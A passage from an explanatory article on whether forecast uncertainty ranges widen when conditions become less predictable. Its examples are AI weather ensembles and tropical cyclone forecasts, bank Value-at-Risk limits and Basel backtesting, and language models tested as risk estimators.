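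A change in conditions can also call for something other than a wider range. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (2026) tested 90% ranges from three models on road speeds. Coverage was close to 90% when traffic flowed freely and dropped moderately in congestion, where the ranges were too narrow. At the edge of a traffic jam, the speed a little later is likely to be either high or very low, but the models gave a single range centred on the speeds in between, which seldom occur.

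An adaptive conformal method made the ranges too wide in free-flowing traffic and still had the worst coverage of all during these transitions. A wide enough range would contain both possibilities, but it would tell a driver only that the stretch of road could take between four and 16 minutes. Two narrow ranges with a probability for each would be more useful, but none of the models can express that with nine quantiles spaced around a single centre.

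## AI weather ensembles and tropical cyclones

An ensemble is a collection of separate forecasts, called members. Weather services build one by running a forecast many times with small differences. Because the members may split into groups, an ensemble can describe a road that will either jam or clear, which nine quantiles around a single centre couldn't. The distance between the members, called the ensemble spread, indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

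Weather is the clearest test of whether ranges respond to conditions, because meteorologists understand why the atmosphere is more predictable on some days than on others. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) explains that small errors grow fastest where the atmosphere is baroclinically unstable, meaning that strong horizontal temperature contrasts can feed new storms. A forecast made in settled weather may stay accurate for a week, while one made as a storm is forming may be badly wrong after three days. This instability is already present in today's weather, so an ensemble's range can widen before any forecast has proved wrong.

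### Spread, error and rank

Spread is usually measured as the standard deviation of the members. In a reliable ensemble, it should match the typical error of the ensemble mean. This match is called the spread-error relation. Across all forecasts with a spread of 2°C, for example, the root mean squared error of the ensemble mean should also be about 2°C, apart from a small correction for the number of members. The spread-skill ratio divides spread by error, so a value below 1 means too little spread.

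A rank histogram instead counts how often the outcome falls in each position among the ranked members. If four members forecast 18, 19, 21 and 24°C and the temperature turns out to be 20°C, the outcome is in the third of five possible positions. Over many forecasts from a reliable ensemble, the outcome falls in each position equally often, so the histogram is flat. A U shape means that the outcome is too often below or above every member, usually because the ensemble has too little spread. A dome suggests too much spread, and a lopsided histogram suggests a bias.

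An ensemble can pass both checks even if its spread doesn't respond at all to changes in predictability. Suppose that, in the earlier example of calm and turbulent days, an ensemble draws 19 members every day from the same overall mixture of outcomes. Its spread and its typical error over all days are both 1.61, so the spread-skill ratio is 1. The rank histogram is flat, with the outcome outside the range of the 19 members on 10% of days. But on turbulent days the typical error is 3, nearly twice the spread, and the outcome is outside the range 34% of the time, compared with 4% on calm days. Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that unreliable ensembles can produce flat histograms.

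### Lead time, averages and difficult days

Spread nearly always grows with lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) shows this for Typhoon Hagibis, which hit Japan in October 2019. The AI model's possible tracks covered a wide area seven days before landfall and a small one a day before. Growth with lead time is a minimum requirement, because an ensemble that widened by the same amount in every forecast would also meet it. Spread can also grow and still be far too small, as in *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026), where it rose steadily with lead time but stayed at about 0.43 of the error throughout.

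An ensemble's spread can also match its error on average. Price and colleagues report spread-skill ratios usually close to 1 for GenCast, and Cheon reports 0.99 for Sonny-ENS. But too much spread in some forecasts can offset too little in others, as happened with time-series models. *Scale-Recursive Rectified Flows for Few-Step Precipitation Ensembles* (2026) notes that this can happen between light and heavy rain, with too much spread in light rain and too little in heavy rain. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) shows that forecast probabilities can be far from observed frequencies even when average diagnostics look right.

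Neither property shows whether spread is larger on less predictable days, because that requires comparing different days at the same place and lead time.

### How the members come to differ

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs the physical ensemble that most AI developers try to beat. The ensemble consists of 50 perturbed copies of an atmospheric simulation. Each starts from a slightly different estimate of the current weather, and random changes to the simulated physics push them further apart. The centre chooses some of the starting differences because they grow fastest, to target the conditions in which forecasts are most likely to fail.

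GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, the type of AI often used to generate images. For each 12-hour step, it starts from random noise and refines it into a global weather map, using the two previous maps as input. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast. Each forecast in the ensemble, called a member, uses different noise and starts from a perturbed estimate of the current weather.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor called FGN. It combines four separately trained networks, whose differences represent uncertainty about the model itself. At every six-hour step, each ensemble member also receives 32 new random numbers, which adjust the network's calculations across the whole globe. Training minimizes CRPS at each location, which favors forecasts whose members differ more where the next state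 is harder to predict. FGN's spread-skill ratio was close to 1 at all lead times.

Like time-series foundation models, GenCast and FGN widen their ranges in unstable weather only if they learned to in training. Cheon studied this in Sonny-ENS, which gets its randomness by switching off random parts of a network. This introduced 3.8 times as much variation near the equator as at latitudes above 45°. But over the next three days, the spread in a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns grew by a factor of 4.2 near 50°N and only 1.5 at the equator. The map of this growth correlated at 0.91 with a physical measure of instability, so the network had learned to amplify differences in roughly the same places as the real atmosphere.

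This may explain why how noise is added often matters little. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026, first released in November 2025), Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues made ensembles from three AI models that normally give a single forecast. They altered the starting conditions in four ways. Two methods added smooth random noise regardless of the weather, and two used the model itself to find the errors growing fastest that day.

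The ensembles were tested on the floods in Pakistan and the heatwave in China in August 2022. Forecasts were scored on how well they separated extreme from ordinary cases, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For extreme rain in Pakistan one day ahead, GraphCast scored about 0.86 with three of the four perturbation methods, while SFNO scored below 0.44 with all four. Worldwide, the perturbation method explained less than 10% of the variation in CRPS, a measure of error in probabilistic forecasts, and the choice of model explained most of it. Perturbations that targeted fast-growing errors did no better than plain noise.

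The perturbation method affected the spread, explaining 30% to 50% of its variation one day ahead for most variables, but this influence faded by day ten. The score for extreme cases depends only on the order in which forecasts rank the cases, so it can't show whether the spread was right, and an ensemble with far too little spread could still score well.

### Sorting forecasts by their own spread

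Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*. Using forecasts from 112 start dates, they sorted every combination of date and location into ten groups by spread and measured the error in each group. Spread is known in advance, so sorting by it avoids the bias that comes from sorting by outcomes.

Error rose with spread for every system tested, including the European physical ensemble. For three AI ensembles trained to give probabilities, the ten-day error in the group with the widest spread was 8.9 to 14.0 times that in the group with the narrowest. These ensembles' errors were 1.10 to 1.20 times their spread one day ahead and 1.17 to 1.30 times ten days ahead, so their spread was only moderately too narrow.

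Adamov and colleagues also made four ensembles by randomly changing the weights of single-forecast models. In one-day forecasts, these ensembles also had larger errors where their spread was larger, but the errors were 2.2 to 3.5 times the spread. An ensemble's spread can therefore be wider for harder forecasts and still be much too narrow.

*Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026) shows another limit of ranking in its river forecasts. Removing the tenth of forecasts with the largest spread cut the typical error by 71%, but removing the tenth with the highest predicted flow, which uses no information about uncertainty, cut it by 65%. Most of the apparent skill at identifying uncertain forecasts could come from big rivers and floods having big errors.

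Weather has the same problem, because the groups in Adamov and colleagues' test combine forecasts from different places and days. Suppose errors at the equator always have a standard deviation of 1, while errors in a stormy region have a standard deviation of 2 on half the days and 6 on the other half. An ensemble that always gives a spread of 1 at the equator and 4.5 in the stormy region would pass the test, even though its spread never changes from day to day.

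*Xaurora* (2026) sorts locations into groups by their spread relative to the global average of the same forecast, and claims that spread can match error in every group only if it depends on the weather pattern. But a fixed map that gave each location its correct average spread would also match. Dividing each location's spread by its own average for the time of year before sorting would separate unpredictable days from unpredictable places.

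Cheon's correlation of 0.91 is also between maps. When he tried to predict how far the three-day spread departed from its usual level, the initial spread explained 1.2% of the variation in the pressure measure, and adding the instability measure raised this to only 1.6%. The spread seems to respond very little to the day's conditions, but he used only eight ensemble members. With so few, chance alone makes the estimated spread wrong by about a quarter, which could hide a real response.

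Small ensembles also affect the spread-error test. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) treated one member of a European centre ensemble as the actual outcome, so the remaining members were a perfectly reliable forecast by construction. Error still appeared to rise too slowly with spread, because chance had put some forecasts in the wrong spread group. Adamov and colleagues used ten members, so their results may understate how well spread identifies difficult cases.

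### Showers and steady rain

Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues (2026) tested two systems that forecast rainfall for the next hour or two, using radar images from Belgium, in *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting*. LDCast is a diffusion model, and STEPS is a conventional method that moves the current rain along and adds random variation. To compare two kinds of rain, each system produced ensembles of 50 forecasts for ten convective events, which bring localized showers, and ten stratiform events, which bring widespread steady rain.

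For rain patterns larger than about 5 kilometres, both systems' squared spread was close to their squared error in both steady rain and showers, although LDCast generally had slightly too little spread. The ensemble members also differed over larger areas in steady rain than in showers. The match within each kind of event is better evidence that the spread responds to predictability than a match averaged over all events would be.

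The ensembles' spread carried information about the kind of rain but almost none about where the forecast was most likely to be wrong. Bonte and colleagues made scrambled copies that kept the ensemble mean, the rainfall intensities and the size of the differences at each scale, but put those differences in random places. The copies did almost as well as the originals on two measures of spatial accuracy. LDCast had been trained on another region, and retraining it on Belgian data might make its spread a better guide to where errors will occur.

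### 178 tropical cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) evaluates forecasts of tropical cyclones, one of the hardest conditions for a forecaster. It covers 178 storms around the world whose winds reached hurricane strength (at least 64 knots). For each storm, every system made one 15-day forecast with 49 or 50 members, starting at least 12 hours before the first recorded wind speed.

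The researchers tested GenCast and FourCastNet 3, an Nvidia model, on the 125 storms from 2021 to 2023 and compared the forecasts with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. They tested FGN and an operational version of GenCast on the 53 storms from 2025 and compared those forecasts with HRES-fc0, the starting conditions of the European centre's high-resolution forecast. Storm positions came from IBTrACS, an archive of observed tracks.

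To score the tracks, the researchers turned the members' positions into a smooth map of probability and took the negative logarithm of the density at the storm's actual position. Lower scores are better, and a score 0.7 lower means about twice the density there. The score penalizes tracks in the wrong place, and more so if they are too close together.

| Years | System | Members with the storm | Track score | Storms on which it beat the physical ensemble |
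|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 75% | 13.31 | 68% |
| 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 74% | 13.39 | 58% |
| 2021–2023 | Physical ensemble | 72% | 13.49 | – |
| 2025 | FGN | 79% | 12.13 | about 90% |
| 2025 | GenCast, operational | 78% | 12.55 | 78% |
| 2025 | Physical ensemble | 66% | 13.06 | – |

On average, FGN put about 2.5 times as much probability density at the storm's position as the physical ensemble. In 2025 the physical ensemble had the worst track score and CRPS in every category of storm strength and every ocean basin. FGN was best in all but two of these groups, with GenCast slightly ahead on tracks for category 3 storms. In the earlier years the ranking changed with storm strength. FourCastNet 3's track score worsened steadily from category 1 to category 5, while the physical ensemble's was worst for category 2 and improved for stronger storms.

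FGN also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures best at nearly all lead times. Its advantage over the physical ensemble was largest in roughly the first week. But the AI models FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physical ensemble's average error in 2025 stayed within 10%.

The rank histograms show whether the wind ranges near the storms were wide enough:

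| Years and reference | AI ensembles | Physical ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023, ERA5 | Too little spread in each location's peak wind; winds too weak at short lead times | Winds often above the reference |
| 2025, HRES-fc0 | Too little spread in peak wind and at intermediate lead times; winds somewhat weak | Too much spread in peak wind and at short and intermediate lead times |

At long lead times, the histograms were nearly flat for the AI models in both periods and for the physical ensemble in 2025. But most of the 2025 storms had faded by then, so the flat histograms are weak evidence about the uncertainty ranges for active cyclones.

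FGN's ranges had about the right width worldwide in Alet and colleagues' tests on 2023 data, but they were too narrow near tropical cyclones in 2025. Both can be true because cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of grid points. If the spread-skill ratio were 0.5 near cyclones and 1 everywhere else, its average over all grid points would still be 0.998. That pattern would resemble the skimping forecaster's.

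The shape of a histogram doesn't fully establish this, because winds that are too weak at the centre of a storm and too strong around it would also fill both ends of the histogram, even with a reasonable spread. The physical ensemble's stronger winds in 2021–2023 probably reflect a known underestimate of cyclone winds in the reference data, ERA5, rather than a fault in the ensemble. Price and colleagues point out that testing against a single best estimate of the weather favours ensembles with too little spread at short lead times, because it ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. This may explain some of the physical ensemble's excess spread early in the forecast, but less of it several days later.

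### Judging only the storms that occurred

All 178 storms selected for the test became hurricanes or their equivalent, which nobody could have known when the forecasts began. Selecting storms this way can make even a perfect ensemble seem to underestimate the wind. In a perfect 49-member ensemble, the actual wind is stronger than every member's forecast 2% of the time. If a third of similar disturbances reach hurricane strength, and that third includes every case in which the wind exceeds all the forecasts, the share among the selected storms would be 6%.

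Selection can therefore explain some of the excess at the top of the AI models' histograms. It should have the opposite effect at the bottom, so the excess there is better evidence of too little spread or a mixture of biases. Selection also favours a system that predicts strong winds, as it favoured the extremist forecaster of Lerch and colleagues. The physical ensemble generally predicted stronger winds than the AI models, so selection may partly explain its advantage on intensity.

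This problem affects the track scores less, since predicting stronger winds doesn't put a storm in the right place. But the scores include only members in which a matching storm formed, and only storms that appeared in at least ten members of every system at five or more lead times. The second rule excluded 12 of the 53 storms in 2025 and 19 of the 125 earlier ones, probably including some of the least predictable. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated known events, and that testing the predicted chance of a cyclone would require periods without one.

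Price and colleagues include those periods in their test of GenCast. They measure the value of a forecast to someone who prepares whenever the probability of a cyclone exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent. Both false alarms and missed storms lower this value. When the loss was 100 times the cost, GenCast's forecasts were worth 11% more than the physical ensemble's one day ahead, 38% more at three days and 106% more at five. Alet and colleagues found that FGN did better than GenCast on this measure. But their comparison of average track errors uses only named cyclones that every model continued to predict.

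Almeida and colleagues chose their two disasters because they were extreme, but they also scored forecasts worldwide for the same month, counting cases with and without extremes. Cheon studied the July 2022 heatwave in England and France and also scored forecasts for the whole year. During the heatwave, the actual temperature fell within the middle 90% of ensemble members at every lead time up to eight days. Bonte and colleagues selected events by the type of rain that fell, which is also known only afterwards, but not by how wrong the forecasts were.

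Researchers could group cyclone forecasts by how far apart the ensemble members' tracks are and compare the position errors in each group. Chalumeau and colleagues already have the positions needed to do this. If the errors increased with the distance between tracks at the same lead time, forecasters could tell in advance which storms' positions were hardest to predict.

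## Bank risk limits: what a fixed-width interval costs

The width of a forecast has direct financial consequences for banks. Every day a large bank estimates how much its trading positions could lose the next day. The estimate limits what its traders may risk and affects how much capital the bank must hold against losses.

The usual estimate is Value-at-Risk, or VaR, a quantile of the next day's loss. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it should lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. A loss larger than the VaR is called a breach. VaR is one end of a prediction interval, and the other end doesn't matter here because an unexpectedly large profit does the bank no harm.

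### A year with 20 turbulent days

Suppose a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Its 99% limit is 2.33. If volatility triples and the limit stays the same, the limit is 0.78 standard deviations from the centre, and losses exceed it on about 22% of days. Over 20 such days, the bank would average about 4.4 breaches instead of 0.2. The other 230 trading days of the year, if calm, would add about 2.3, for a total of about seven.

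Breaches are also larger on turbulent days, exceeding the limit by 1.7 on average, versus 0.34 on calm days. The table compares this limit with two others over the same year.

| Limit | Breaches, 230 calm days | Breaches, 20 turbulent days | Average limit | Total loss beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.33 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.33 | 8.3 |
| Fixed at 3.50 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.50 | 3.6 |
| Responsive, 2.33 and 6.98 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.70 | 1.0 |

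The fixed limit of 3.50 produces the right number of breaches over the year, 2.5 in 250 days, but losses exceed it on 12% of turbulent days. It is also 30% higher on average than the responsive limit, so it requires more capital if capital is proportional to the limit.

International rules penalize a bank for having too many breaches. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* defines three zones by the number of breaches in the past 250 trading days. Up to four breaches put a bank in the green zone, where the multiplier on its capital requirement is 1.50. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, where the multiplier increases with each breach, from 1.70 to 1.92. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2.00 and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use its model. The capital requirement now depends on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases,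 but the bank-wide breach count still uses the 99% VaR.

Seven breaches put the bank with the 2.33 limit in the amber zone with a multiplier of 1.83, which raises its requirement by 22%. But by chance, the same bank would have four or fewer breaches in about 18% of such years and face no penalty, and in about 12% it would reach the red zone. The penalty also comes after the losses it is meant to guard against.

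### Counting breaches and looking for clusters

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the boundaries. If a 99% limit is accurate and breaches are independent from day to day, a bank will have five or more breaches in 10.8% of years and seven or more in 1.4%. Seven breaches in a year are therefore strong evidence that something is wrong. But with a cut-off of seven, a limit with only 97% coverage would still pass 37.5% of the time, because one year contains too few breaches to distinguish it reliably from an accurate 99% limit.

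Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, sets out the standard statistical version of this check, which Kupiec proposed in 1995. With N breaches in T days, an observed rate r = N/T and a target rate p, the statistic is

K = 2 × ln[((1 − r)/(1 − p))^(T − N) × (r/p)^N]

The test statistic is zero when the observed breach rate equals the target and grows as the gap between them widens. Three breaches in 250 days give a value of about 0.1, and seven give 5.5. The usual cut-off is 3.84. In large samples, the statistic for an accurate limit exceeds that value about 5% of the time.

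This formula uses only the total number of breaches. A bank with the fixed limit of 3.50 would pass in a typical year even though nearly all its breaches come in the same 20 days. The count can flag the limit of 2.33, but it can't distinguish a limit that fails in turbulent markets from one that is slightly too low all year. In Campbell's example, four breaches in a row leave a bank's multiplier unchanged under the Basel rules, although they may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly over time.

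Christoffersen's chain test checks for such clusters by testing whether a breach is more likely the day after another breach. With the limit of 3.50, a breach follows about 11% of days with a breach and 0.9% of other days. But the test would need several years of data to show this, because the bank would have breaches on two consecutive days only about once every three and a half years. Campbell also describes a later test by Christoffersen and Pelletier that uses the number of days between breaches, so it can detect clusters even when no two breaches fall on consecutive days.

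The Basel rules restrict how quickly some limits can respond. For the checks on individual trading desks, a bank must calculate VaR from the latest 12 months of data, weighting each day equally. It may not rescale past returns in a way that shortens this period, although it may scale them up to reflect a recent stress period if it tells its supervisor beforehand. In the example, once all 20 turbulent days are in the 12-month window, the 99% limit is about 3.5, only a quarter of the way from 2.33 to the 6.98 needed during the turbulence. It then stays near 3.5 for most of the following year, even though markets have calmed down.

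### Breaches at large US banks

Real banks' limits have failed in much the same way as the limit of 3.50. For *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) obtained the daily trading results and 99% VaRs of six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. At four of the banks, the average VaR was 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that the bank exceeded on one day in a hundred.

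The six banks breached their limits 16 times in total, when about 36 breaches would have been normal. Fourteen of the 16 came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. The breach rate was about 3.6% in those three months and 0.06% the rest of the time. One bank's worst loss exceeded its limit by 15 standard deviations of its daily results.

Berkowitz and O'Brien compared these limits with GARCH limits calculated only from each bank's past profits and losses. At four of the five banks that had breaches in the crisis, the GARCH limits rose to between 80% and 250% above their average for the previous three months, while the banks' own limits moved by between −20% and +30%. The banks' limits moved less even though the banks had detailed information about their current positions, which the GARCH model did not use.

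GARCH didn't prevent breaches in the crisis, though. Losses breached its limits 20 times in those three months, compared with 14 times for the banks' own limits, because the GARCH limits started lower. The total loss beyond the limits was about the same under both. But with GARCH, five of the six banks could have had this protection with lower limits on average over the whole period. The comparison somewhat favors GARCH, because the researchers fitted it to the first 165 days, which for most banks ran into August 1998, and tested it on new data only after that.

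The same pattern returned in the 2007–09 financial crisis. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five had breach rates statistically indistinguishable from 1%, but all five failed the test for clustering because almost all their breaches came after June 2007. In the crisis, the rates were between 2.7% and 4% at three banks, and 5% and 10% at the other two.

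Most of these banks used historical simulation, which applies past market movements to current positions and calculates the VaR from the resulting losses. The five banks' data covered about three years on average and entered the model about a month late. The limits therefore rose over months, while the size of daily profits and losses changed within weeks. GARCH limits were also breached too often in the crisis, but less often than the banks' own limits, and the GARCH breaches didn't cluster. A follow-up paper, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), found that the banks' limits were too high again after the crisis.

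According to the Risk.net article *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, about three dozen US banks together had between 10 and 30 breaches a quarter from late 2021 to early 2023, up from at most seven in each of the previous six quarters. With accurate 99% limits, 36 banks would have about 22 breaches a quarter. The limits therefore seem to have been much too wide in the quiet period and about right on average in the volatile one. The article treats the rise as a sign that some models fell short, which is still possible because the average could hide a few banks with many breaches.

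### A limit weighted by market conditions

In February 2026, Schmitt, in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, proposed a conformal method for this problem. It takes a VaR forecast from any model and adds a buffer calculated from the model's past errors. Adaptive conformal inference learns from breaches, which are rare at the 99% level. Schmitt's method instead gives each past error a weight:

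weight = exp(−λ × age in days) × exp(−distance² / 2h²)

The first factor gives more weight to recent errors. With λ at 0.005, an error from 139 days ago counts half as much as a new one. The second factor gives more weight to errors from days when the market resembled today's. The distance between two days depends on volatility over the previous 21 days and the average size of returns over the previous five. A day one bandwidth h away keeps 61% of its weight, and a day three bandwidths away keeps 1%. The buffer is roughly the 99% quantile of the weighted errors. If too few past days are similar, the method drops the second factor and weights errors by age alone.

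Both market measures are calculated from past returns, so the buffer can't widen before the first bad day, but it can widen after large movements that didn't breach the limit.

Schmitt chose the settings on data up to January 2018 and tested the method on the following seven years, which include the COVID-19 crash of 2020. He applied it to an index of US stocks and 16 US stock portfolios. The table gives averages over the portfolios. The breach rates are for the fifth of days with the highest recent volatility, and the target is 1%. The limits are losses as a percentage of the portfolio, averaged over all days.

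| Correction | Historical simulation: breaches | Historical simulation: limit | GARCH: breaches | GARCH: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55% | 3.89% | 0.89% | 3.23% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 1.64% | 5.21% | 0.54% | 3.99% |
| Weighted by age only | 1.21% | 5.54% | 0.59% | 3.88% |
| Weighted by age and conditions | 0.82% | 6.27% | 0.45% | 4.63% |

With historical simulation, the new method cut the breach rate in volatile markets from 3.55% to 0.82%, but it raised the average limit by 61%, so some of the improvement comes from higher limits in general. On the index, its breach rate over all days was 0.63%, below the 1% target. The difference from adaptive conformal inference is less certain than 16 portfolios suggest, because they all hold US stocks over the same days. On the index alone, the two methods had three and eight breaches in the most volatile fifth of days, a difference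 that could be due to chance.

The choice of forecasting model mattered more than the correction. GARCH without any correction had fewer breaches in volatile markets than historical simulation with adaptive conformal inference, and GARCH's average limit was 38% lower. Historical simulation on the index failed a test of whether past information predicts breaches, whichever correction was used. Schmitt concludes that a conformal correction can complement a model that follows market conditions but can't replace one.

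GARCH was weak in calm markets. On the index, its age-weighted limits were breached on 2.28% of days in the calmest fifth and 0.57% in the most volatile fifth. This may be because a shock that ends a calm spell arrives when the limit is lowest. Weighting by conditions as well as age lowered the calm-market rate to 1.42% and raised the average limit by 17%.

### Language models as risk estimators

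A language model can also estimate VaR directly. *In the Beginning was the Word* (Pele, Bolovăneanu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on nine indices of stocks, bonds, commodities and cryptocurrencies from October 2021 to March 2024. Each model received between 30 and 150 days of past returns as strings of digits, without any news, and generated 1,024 possible returns for the next day. The 1% quantile of these was its VaR estimate.

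Depending on the index and the length of the history, losses exceeded GPT-4's limits on 6% to 11% of days and GPT-4o's on 5% to 11%. If returns are normally distributed, a limit that losses exceed on 10% of days is only 55% of the correct size. Extending the history from 30 to 150 days made no consistent difference.

GPT-3.5 did much better with 30 days of history, with breach rates between 0.5% and 1.5%. With 150 days, it had no breaches on eight of the nine indices. This counted as accurate under the researchers' version of the Basel zones, which penalizes only too many breaches. But an accurate 99% limit has less than a 1% chance of going about 480 days without a breach, so the 150-day limits were almost certainly too high.

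The researchers' test for clustering adds little here. They interpret GPT-3.5's poor results with long histories as a sign that breaches were not independent, but with no breaches there is nothing to cluster, so the test reflects only the number of breaches. They also don't report breach rates by level of volatility, so GPT-3.5's good average breach rate with 30 days of history could come from limits that followed the market or from limits that were too high on some days and too low on others.

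All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better. A bank could also use a specialized model. Pele and colleagues describe research in which Google's TimesFM, further trained on stock returns, often had breach rates closer to the target than conventional models did. Another option is to adjust an existing forecast with a language model, as Mohanty tried with headline scores, but those scores never improved on option prices.

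### Handing difficult cases to a person

Outside banking, an organization might let an AI system act alone when its interval is narrow and hand the case to a person when the interval is wide. An electricity company could do this with demand forecasts, or a hospital with admissions forecasts.

In the earlier example of calm and turbulent days, suppose a person takes over whenever the full width of the interval exceeds 6. The responsive forecaster's interval is 3.29 wide on calm days and 9.87 wide on turbulent ones, so the person handles only the turbulent days, which are a fifth of the total. The fixed forecaster's interval is always 4.74 wide, so the person never takes over, even on turbulent days, when the interval contains the outcome only 57% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 4 would send the person every case from the fixed forecaster, calm days included.

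The skimping forecaster, with widths of 3.74 and 6.84, sorts the days correctly even though its turbulent-day intervals are too narrow. An organization can therefore still use ranges that widen too little to decide which cases to hand over, provided it sets the threshold from the system's own widths, such as the widest fifth. A threshold of 8 would suit the responsive forecaster, but the skimping forecaster's intervals would never reach it.

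When many organizations rely on fixed widths, they can also run short at the same time. Suppose ten hospitals each keep enough spare beds to cover forecast errors on 99% of calm days. If their errors are independent, three or more will run out on the same day about once in 9,000 days. If an epidemic triples the typical error everywhere, each hospital runs out on 22% of days, and three or more run out together on 38% of days, even if their errors during the epidemic are still independent. Any plan to borrow beds from a neighbour then fails when it is most needed.

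Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the correlations between banks' daily results were mostly below 0.2 and stayed low during the 1998 crisis. Those correlations would have suggested that the banks' buffers were unlikely to fail together, yet five of the six banks had breaches within the same three months.

### Limits that widen too readily

A range that widens after every surprise also has drawbacks. O'Brien and Szerszen found that GARCH limits widened too much after large one-day losses in the financial crisis, which made them worse than the better banks' own limits at predicting how much the next day's results would move. After a one-off shock, a bank with a GARCH limit spends weeks holding more capital than it needs. In a system that refers cases with wide ranges to a person, each unnecessarily wide range takes up time that person could spend on difficult cases.

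If every bank's limit rises at once, the market itself can also be affected, because traders who have reached their allowance must sell, which can push prices down further. O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that this effect was strong in the financial crisis, because the banks' limits took months to adjust. That is a point in favor of slow limits, and a faster limit that helps one bank may not help if every bank adopts one.

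Incentives can push banks towards limits that are too wide. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, suggests that supervisors' one-sided penalties help explain the high VaRs that Berkowitz and O'Brien found. A bank with no breaches faces no extra multiplier, even if its VaR is a poor measure of its actual risk. But a high VaR also raises the bank's capital requirement, which Manganelli notes can affect its ability to compete.

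### Can past data quantify uncertainty at all?

Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, thinks researchers in this area often expect too much from intervals. In *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (2026), he argues that the probability attached to a prediction interval depends on a chain of modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and that the uncertainty in those decisions can't be quantified either. Almost every method assumes a normal distribution, runs simulations or takes quantiles of past errors, as conformal prediction does. He writes that a good engineer just doubles the error bars. He also doubts that intervals change many policy decisions. He thinks people want to know what to do if the forecast is wrong and how they would recover.

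He is right that no amount of past data can establish that the next crisis will resemble earlier ones. Intervals are still defensible, because we can check them without knowing whether the model behind them is true. Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests use only the limits and the losses, and they exposed faults in bank models with thousands of market variables. Adaptive conformal inference guarantees its long-run coverage whatever the data, though not its coverage over a single bad month.

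Banks can also measure some of the uncertainty about the model itself. In *Model Risk of Risk Models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues report that different risk models give similar readings in calm periods and disagree much more when markets are in distress. A bank that runs several models can treat growing disagreement as a warning, although all of them may miss the same risk.

Doubling a fixed-width interval still leaves its width fixed, and it does poorly in the example. The doubled limit of 4.66 is almost never breached on calm days, but losses exceed it on 6% of turbulent days, six times the target. It is also 73% higher than the responsive limit's average. Doubling a range that already adjusts to conditions would make more sense, as an allowance for what the model leaves out.

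Bank capital is also a case where the width of an interval changes a decision every day. Recht's objection is stronger for one-off forecasts, such as the effect of a new law on economic growth, which have no series of similar outcomes to test against. Even an accurate 99% limit does not show how large a loss beyond it could be. The bank that overshot its limit by 15 standard deviations in 1998 would have overshot the GARCH limit by 13, so it needed a plan for surviving such a loss with either model.
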